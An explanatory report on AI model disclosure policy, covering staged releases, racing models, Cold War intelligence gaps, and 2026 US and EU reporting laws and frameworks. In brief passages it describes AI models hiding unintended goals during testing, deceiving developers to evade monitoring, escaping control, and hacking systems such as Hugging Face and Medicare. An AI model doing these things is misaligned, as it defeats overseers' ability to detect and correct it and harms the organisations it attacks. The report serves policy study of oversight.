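OpenAI carried out the best-known early experiment in withholding a language model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments.

OpenAI then released larger versions in steps, and watched for misuse between them:

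| Date in 2019 | Weights in the released version |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and published their own version of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original, to show that a malicious group could do the same. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan used the comparison with computer security against OpenAI, objecting that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

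That comparison is weak because a software maker uses the month to write a fix, whereas nobody was about to fix the public's tendency to believe well-written text. Richard Socher, chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, changed his argument during the dispute. He first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a similar model in full, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them to prepare defences.

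When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Anyone has been able to download GPT-2 since, and no large disinformation campaign is known to have depended on it, which is reasonable evidence that the model itself was not very dangerous. OpenAI's statement is often taken as proof that it had exaggerated the danger, but much of the misuse it feared would have been hard to detect, and the company had no way to measure what an immediate release would have caused.

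The delay lasted about six months, until two students replicated the model with borrowed computing power. A frontier model today costs far too much for students to copy, so withholding its weights should delay replication for longer, but rival companies and open-weight developers can still catch up.

GPT-2 also set a precedent for restricting access to a model. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to its successor, GPT-3, over the internet and never released the weights. This let the company cut off people who misused the model, but it also brought in revenue, so outsiders could no longer easily tell whether OpenAI was withholding the weights out of caution or commercial interest.

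### Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It announced the model and published test results, but offered access only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations.

This plan fits Shevlane and Dafoe's test much better than the GPT-2 delay did. Software flaws can be repaired, and Anthropic gave the model to people able to repair them. At the announcement, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. It said more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were not yet repaired. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone that day, attackers could have begun searching for the same flaws.

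Mozilla repaired many more Firefox flaws that April, which is the clearest sign that the time was useful. Early access was only part of the reason, because Mozilla also has a capable security team. A small company that maintains hospital software might have found as many flaws but taken far longer to repair them.

The selected organisations had the model for nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, on 9 June. If open-weight models take six to seven months to match it at hacking, as they recently have, criminals will have an equivalent without safeguards around December 2026 or January 2027. That would give defenders eight or nine months from the April announcement, although open-weight developers may be faster or slower this time.

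Restricting access also has drawbacks. Anthropic had to decide who counted as a defender, and large American technology companies were the obvious choice because so many people use their software. A hospital could install those companies' fixes, but it couldn't use the model to search its own systems for flaws.

No one knows how many attacks the restriction prevented, either. The number of repaired flaws shows only that defenders used the time. A fair comparison would require knowing how many of those flaws attackers would have found with a public version, and how much faster other defenders would have worked with it.

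### Delaying release while internal use continues

A company can restrict a model's release and still use it to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that this may be more dangerous than releasing the model. Its author is mainly concerned about AI taking control from people or helping a few people seize power.

Suppose employees use Heron to do most of the research for its successor. If Heron has goals its makers didn't intend, it may build the same goals into the successor, which may be capable enough to hide the problem when the company tests it to decide whether to release it. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the important decision is whether to use Heron for research inside the company, because a check before public release comes too late.

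Delay leaves everyone else working with weaker models. Outside researchers can't study the best ones or use them for safety work, and the public has a poor idea of how far the technology has advanced. A limited release to chosen partners gives up most of the benefits of a public release, in the author's view. The post recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use. Its author would have released Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic trained it.

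The obvious objection to releasing models publicly is that criminals and terrorists can use them too. The post largely accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse over weeks or months. It considers the effect over the next one to five years unclear. After that, it expects delay to do more harm than good, partly because a society that sees no new models for a long time may then face a sudden jump in what attackers can do.

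Whether openness adds risk may also depend on the type of misuse. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but a company can train a model to refuse dangerous questions about viruses without hindering many defenders. In computer security, attackers and defenders often make the same request. For example, a criminal and a hospital's security team may both ask the model to find a software flaw.

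Perhaps the largest drawback, according to the post, is that rivals can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its answers. This speeds up AI development and shrinks the leader's advantage, which is the danger Bostrom described. Developers can try to block such use, but the post presents this as only a partial remedy.

The argument is persuasive about AI takeover but weaker about Mythos Preview. Its author reasoned that the model posed little risk of a *global* catastrophe. But the risk of an attack that closed a hundred hospitals would still be a very good reason to wait a few weeks, even though such an attack would fall well short of a global catastrophe. The delay also gave defenders time to finish specific work. The author's concern is stronger when a company withholds a model indefinitely and nobody outside can use the time to prepare.

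The post describes its conclusions as tentative and acknowledges that delaying public release could turn out to be a useful first step toward slowing internal use. If a company published its internal models' abilities as soon as it knew them, it would address part of the concern about public understanding without giving attackers access, but this would not stop a faulty model from building its successor.

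### A race between two teams

Publishing an AI model's abilities might cause harm if it leads rival developers to take more risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a mathematical model of teams racing to build a very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. When *μ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

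A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety. The following example has two teams, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

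**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** Suppose both teams choose complete safety, a level of 1, and one considers lowering its level to 0.99. Its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 50.5%, which would gain it 0.005 points. But its AI would be 1 percentage point more likely to fail in the half of races it already wins, which would lose it 0.005 points. The gain and loss cancel out, so both teams stay at 1 and the risk of disaster is zero.

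**Each team knows only its own capability.** In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. A team with capability 1 chooses safety 0.5 and has an even chance of being ahead. If it cuts safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 1 percentage point. Its AI works about half the time, so its chance of winning with a working AI rises by 0.005. It loses the same amount because its AI fails more often in the cases where it would have won anyway. The more capable team always wins. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

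**Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader now has to consider whether its rival could overtake it by cutting safety. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses safety 0.8, the rival can win with any safety level below 0.5. With enmity 1, the rival prefers even a small chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, because the rival would then need a safety level below zero to win. So the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

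Call the lead Δ. Small leads are more common than large ones, and the probability density of each lead is (2 − Δ)/2. The average risk is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × (2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12 ≈ 42%

Knowing the rival's capability has raised the risk of disaster from 33% to 42%. Some individual races show why:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
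| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 70% | 90% |

Knowing how far along rivals are makes the race safer when the teams are far apart, because the leader has less need to rush, but more dangerous when they are close. The danger is greatest when two strong teams would each have assumed, without that knowledge, that they were comfortably ahead. This is a problem for advocates of openness because the leading AI companies are strong and close together.

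The average result also depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. Applying the same rules to other values gives these risks:

| Enmity | *μ* | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, the race is safer when the teams know about each other. The paper's summary states that more information increases the danger, but according to its main text, more information can reduce the danger when enmity is low and capability matters less. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every column or leaves it at zero. Two companies that trust each other, or expect to share in each other's success, have less reason to cut corners, whatever they know about each other.

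The zeros in the table have little practical value because a company can't avoid knowing how good its own researchers are. Comparing the last two columns is more useful. Real AI companies are already partway toward the last one, because they can test each other's public models and their employees gossip. A company that hides its test results may therefore keep hospitals and legislators ignorant without making its rivals much less certain of how they compare.

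The model also includes only the racing teams, and nobody in it uses information to repair software, pass a law or negotiate a truce. It can show that disclosure makes a race more dangerous, but not that disclosure does more harm than good overall.

### What changes when luck matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Research is rarely so predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They kept most of the set-up but made the probability that team 1 wins

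*P* = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, *k* is a team's capability minus its safety, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is low, a team that is behind often wins by luck. When *m* is very high, the slightest lead settles the matter. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and more than 99% if *m* is 50.

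Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is usually safer when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness (*m*) is high. In the example they plotted, with enmity 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, this happens above about *m* = 6.

Luck has the largest effect on safety when rivals are closely matched and know how close they are. If a small lead guarantees victory, they have a strong reason to cut safety. If luck matters so much that a small lead barely improves their chances, cutting safety raises the risk of disaster for very little gain, and both sides become more careful. Rivals who don't know how close they are respond less to the role of luck. They still fear being behind, so weak teams still take large risks.

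Above the switch, openness can also add little danger. In the limiting case where luck plays no part, the rules in the two-team example give a risk of about 49% in the plotted race, whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities.

The case for hiding capabilities from rivals depends heavily on *m*, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and researchers know what will work. They give the race for the atomic bomb as an example of one that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much better, and governments were spending heavily and guarding their work.

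Frontier AI has some features of a decisive race. Developers can predict fairly well that more computing power will improve a model, so effort produces results. But companies often overtake one another, and being second for a few months has not put any of the leaders out of business. That would change if the first company to automate its research gained a lead nobody else could close.

They also find that, whatever the rivals know, the race becomes more dangerous if the losing team's work can also cause a disaster, because each side's own caution protects it less. AI companies are in this position, since a company that trains its models carefully can still suffer from an accident at a careless competitor.

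Other models of technology races suggest that the relationship between rivals matters as much as the information. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the other side agrees not to pursue a dangerous one. The bargain would be hard to keep if neither side could see what the other was building.

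### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In these models, a team that can't see its rival still knows how capable rivals tend to be, but real governments can be badly wrong about this. During the 1950s, American officials twice believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in weapons when it was behind.

The first scare concerned long-range bombers. At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same ten bombers past the reviewing stand six times, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). Observers thought they had seen many more aircraft and used their count to estimate Soviet production. Advocates of air power in the United States demanded more bombers to close the apparent gap.

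American spy planes helped correct the mistake. The U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. Flights that summer photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found none of the Bison bombers that had worried the Americans. According to the C&E Museum, President Eisenhower's White House could then refuse the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s.

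But the government kept the flights secret. When the CIA released lower estimates of Soviet bomber production in November 1956, it didn't name their source, and some members of Congress didn't know about the photographs. This secrecy helped prolong the dispute in the United States and the false fear that Soviet secrecy had created.

The missile gap followed in 1957, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that Soviet leaders hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, but the United States hurried to build its own instead of giving up.

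By 1961 better intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had 40. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the earlier estimates reasonable but wrong, and credits aerial and satellite photography with correcting them. Khrushchev could exaggerate only because outsiders could not count his missiles.

The false estimates were only one cause of the arms race. The United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Military planners and politicians had other reasons to want them. Still, the mistake led the government to hurry when it had little to fear from the Soviet missile force.

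Secrecy also led the American government to underestimate Soviet progress before it went on to overestimate it. The National Security Archive (2020) notes that American intelligence missed almost every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the first long-range missile tests and Sputnik, the first satellite.

Openness can also start a race, as Sputnik showed. Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme before the Soviet launch in October 1957. Everyone could see that the Soviet satellite worked, and the United States launched its own within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its neighbours. This suggests that hiding a capability can sometimes prevent a race, though few of those neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known.

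Some scientists who worked on the atomic bomb later thought that mistaken fears about Germany had driven the project. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into nuclear weapons, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government-led AI project could repeat this error, and says Western observers have overestimated China's progress in AI before. It recommends that such a project spend heavily on finding out how advanced China's AI is, for instance by tracking how much electricity its data centres use.

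Secret intelligence of that kind could calm the officials who read it. But unless the government shared its findings, AI companies and legislators would still be reacting to rumours and boasts, much as Congress was in 1956. A government might have a good reason to refuse, since explaining how it knows about a rival's data centres could help the rival hide them.

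## Confidential reporting to governments

A company can warn a government about a dangerous model without telling criminals or rivals. Most of the new laws on frontier AI therefore require developers to publish general safety documents and send more sensitive information to officials in confidence. Organizations at risk, such as hospitals, benefit only if officials receive the warning early enough and can pass it on.

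### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice explains how their makers can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Other American states are considering legislation, including Illinois with SB 315.

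| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, defined in much the same way | Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
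| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What officials receive | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents |
| When | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries every three months | Model report by the time of market release; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
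| What the public receives | Safety framework; a report on each new model at release | Safety framework | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where these help to reduce risk |
| What companies may remove | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar information | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
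| Internal deployment | Covered | Covered | Partly covered |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, only the attorney general can bring a case (McGuireWoods, 2025), and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The European Commission could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion.

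Outsiders can't easily check which models the laws cover, because the thresholds depend on training figures that developers keep secret.

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company that redacts part of a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then find out whether the company had used redactions to hide something embarrassing.

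### What California would learn about Heron

Heron's makers would have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally. Suppose they do this at the end of each quarter. Employees start using Heron on 1 April, so the first summary to cover it could arrive as late as 30 June, the day before the company publishes the system card.

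That summary might not mention hospitals. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does one of three things:

- It gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human supervision.
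- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

A gang that directs Heron step by step through an attack on a hospital doesn't seem to fit any of these. The company could therefore leave this ability out of both its confidential summary and the public report the law requires at release, although many developers publish more than they have to.

Even if the summary described the danger, the state might not warn the hospital. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them under California's open-records law. Officials may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. Officials could still strengthen the state's own networks or press the company to warn the makers of hospital software.

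The EU's AI Office would hear about Heron sooner. A developer must notify the office within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen before training ends. But the notice is about the amount of computing power, and the report on what the model can do isn't due until the developer puts the model on the European market.

### Incidents and enforcement

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone is hurt. The only other incidents it must report are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving it to get round monitoring. The deception counts only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

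Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which isn't known to have injured anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho's newspaper that the veto was a mistake.

The Australian Medicare breach doesn't seem to meet the definition either. If it had, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it. Counting from 12 August, by when the company had recorded the breach, the deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australian government. But the report would have gone to California, and SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to tell the owner of a hacked system. The deadline also doesn't address late detection, which caused most of the delay.

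OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would address the late detection in Australia, but the victim would still need a right to be told.

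Enforcement of SB 53 has been limited so far. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has confirmed the accusation.

California has acted more forcefully under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, then served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California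 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

Investigators can get much more information from a company's files with a subpoena than from a quarterly summary. But they usually send one after something has gone wrong, so subpoenas are a poor way to get early warning.

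### The federal framework

The federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a framework through which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

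The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. Heron's makers give the model to 40 software firms on 1 July, so the government could start testing it on 1 June, two months after employees began using it and four months before the public can.

Another part of the order could help a hospital more directly. It directed agencies to make cybersecurity tools, and where appropriate the powerful models themselves, available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

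Officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had read it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August the leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) collects their accounts.

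According to these accounts, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Officials asked companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

The companies would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access during the review. If that is right, the framework briefly restricts internal deployment, which none of the laws in the table does. The restriction would come late, though, because Heron's employees would already have been using the model for two months.

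The framework was still unpublished in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra for review. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still called for public criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

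The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now renamed CAISSI), has also become less open. It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, Independent en Español reported in November in *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports had stopped. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so a company could send it a lot of confidential information that nobody there had time to study.

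### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

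Under the accord, companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, assign an internal team to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board members review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal means of enforcement. The audit reports go to the company's board. The accord may make companies more careful, but it doesn't set up a system for informing the government or the public.

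The companies agreed on dates when they met officials again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they are to set up the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will monitor their models by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold its first board review by the same day. Nobody can judge whether the companies have kept their promises until then.

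### Secret tests and secret rules

Officials have a good reason to hide some of their tests. Publishing the exact tasks used to judge whether a model is dangerous would show attackers what to try, and a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them. A columnist for Semafor writes that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. He thinks the framework's practical purpose is to give the government a head start on new abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway because they matter for both attack and defence.

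The head start is valuable, but the government may use it in ways that don't help hospitals. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to keep some flaws secret. It reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Hackers then stole and published the NSA's method, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used this method, disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a repair two months earlier, but many hospitals hadn't installed it, and they would have had more time to do so if the NSA had told Microsoft sooner.

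The theft also illustrates a danger the Congressional Research Service sees in the new arrangement. If the government keeps sensitive details about many companies' models in one place, foreign spies have more reason to try to steal them.

Critics of the framework mostly accept that the test questions should stay secret. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, wants the government to publish the definitions and criteria. He argues in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, that outsiders otherwise can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its maker had friends in the White House. They would have the same doubt about a model that failed.

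People with different views of regulation share this concern. In a post that Nolan quotes, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, fears a secret and arbitrary licensing system. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer government-approved models and that they have no clear way to get approval for their own.

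The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with clearances, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

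This would answer much of the criticism without helping attackers. A hospital could find out whether it qualifies for early access, and a legislator would know that someone outside the NSA had checked its work. The public still wouldn't see the results. The government could also name the models it tested and report whether it found a serious problem, once the developer had fixed it.

### Four kinds of information about internal models

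Laws can require confidential reports without requiring the right information in them. Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about the models they use internally, sort this information into four categories, and consider the dangers of disclosing each.

| Category | Examples | Danger of publishing it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far the internal model is ahead of public ones; the share of computing power it uses | Rivals learn the company's plans or speed up their own research | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish rough figures |
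| Usage | Which tasks the model does; how long it works without human direction | Rivals copy the company's way of working | Publish a general summary and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors the model; whether it has tried to fool the monitors | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to avoid detection | Send details through secure channels |
| Governance | Who may use the model; which uses the company forbids | Weak rules embarrass the company; rivals use them to excuse their own | Let outsiders review the details in confidence |

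A company can usually publish how it trains a model to behave well, because this reveals few specific weaknesses. It should be more careful about publishing details of the filters and monitors that catch bad behaviour, since someone who knows how they work may find a way around them.

Charnock and colleagues would begin with four questions that they think are useful and fairly safe to answer:

- What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and what will it do if it finds some?
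- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the company's training process does a human expert review?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do best on safety measures and governance. Both require companies to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The EU's Code does better on usage, because it requires model reports to describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

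The laws are weakest on reporting capabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a company must disclose about its internal models. A developer could describe its risk assessment in general terms without saying that its internal model is far more capable than its public one. Only the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, for example, showed how close AI had come to doubling the speed of the company's research.

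Charnock and colleagues also suggest better timing, with a report every 90 days or whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. Heron's makers would then report on 1 April, when employees start using it, three months before the system card. Frequent reports take staff time, and companies might rush them, but a report could be short when little has changed.

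### What the public doesn't learn

Private reporting can leave the public with very uneven information. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on the effects of models already in use. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* covers 13 organisations and finds that developers increasingly share information in private.

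The public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but not how common harms and serious incidents are. The organisations that lead in reporting incidents and violations of their rules have made moderate progress since 2025, and the rest have made little. Companies report AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, for example, but outsiders don't know how often people use the models for other kinds of abuse.

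Partnership on AI also found that companies focus more on security than on broader harm. They voluntarily report some security incidents, which helps others detect the same threat, but often overlook harm to users and society. Confidential reporting laws may reinforce this habit because they focus on catastrophes and hacking. A company could comply with SB 53 without telling anyone that its model often gives patients dangerous medical advice.

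From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the figures combined and the companies' names removed. Legislators could use it to see whether incidents are becoming more common. But voters wouldn't learn which company was responsible, and hospitals wouldn't get the details they need to repair their systems. Because the definition of an incident is narrow, the total may also be close to zero even in a year with many smaller attacks.

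Some of the missing information would be safe to publish. Partnership on AI notes that companies running their own models can track how people use them without invading anyone's privacy, and that this can inform public policy. A company could publish how often it blocked attempts at fraud or hacking without explaining how it detected them.

### The case for mandatory capability reporting

A government that doesn't know what unreleased models can do may act too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments should require developers to report incidents, their stocks of AI chips and their models' capabilities. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He wants governments to be able to halt AI development if they decide they must.

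He argues for early reports because a dangerous model is hard to get rid of once it exists. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small group of chips can run it afterwards. The developer makes many copies during training, and there is no known way to prove to another country that all of them are gone. A government that first hears about such a model at release has therefore lost its easiest chance to prevent the danger.

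A reader who doubts that AI could cause extinction can still accept much of this. A health ministry that wants to protect hospitals from Heron also needs to know about its abilities before release. Mandatory reporting doesn't commit a government to halting anything, and it is far less burdensome than a halt would be. But it would give officials more power over companies, and some officials might use that power to punish political opponents or help a favoured competitor.

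Deciding what to report is harder. Barnett acknowledges that tests often miss important abilities and that nobody can reliably convert a test score into a level of risk. Officials could receive every score for Heron and still not know how many hospitals it endangers. Reports that compare each new model with the previous one would be more useful, because a sudden jump in scores would give officials a reason to investigate even if they can't say exactly how dangerous the new model is.

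A bill before Congress, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and planned use. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

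The bill would close the largest gap in the present framework, which is that a company can decline to take part. It would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. But a company would only have to meet the duty before release, so its employees could use Heron for months before the NSA saw it. The bill would also give more authority to the NSA, whose secrecy and mixed interests critics already dislike. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a rival bill, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI.

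A compulsory report may still be wrong. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check them. They think the temptation is weak, because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim proves false. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These deterrents work only if someone eventually discovers the false statement, and they don't prevent honest mistakes, such as relying on a test that fails to reveal what Heron can do.

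## Auditors, employees and proposals for open research

A mistake in a company's report to a government can go unnoticed if only the company knows the facts. Outside evaluators can check the company's claims, and employees can reveal what it leaves out. Some researchers want companies to publish nearly all their research so that anyone could check it.

### How long evaluators get

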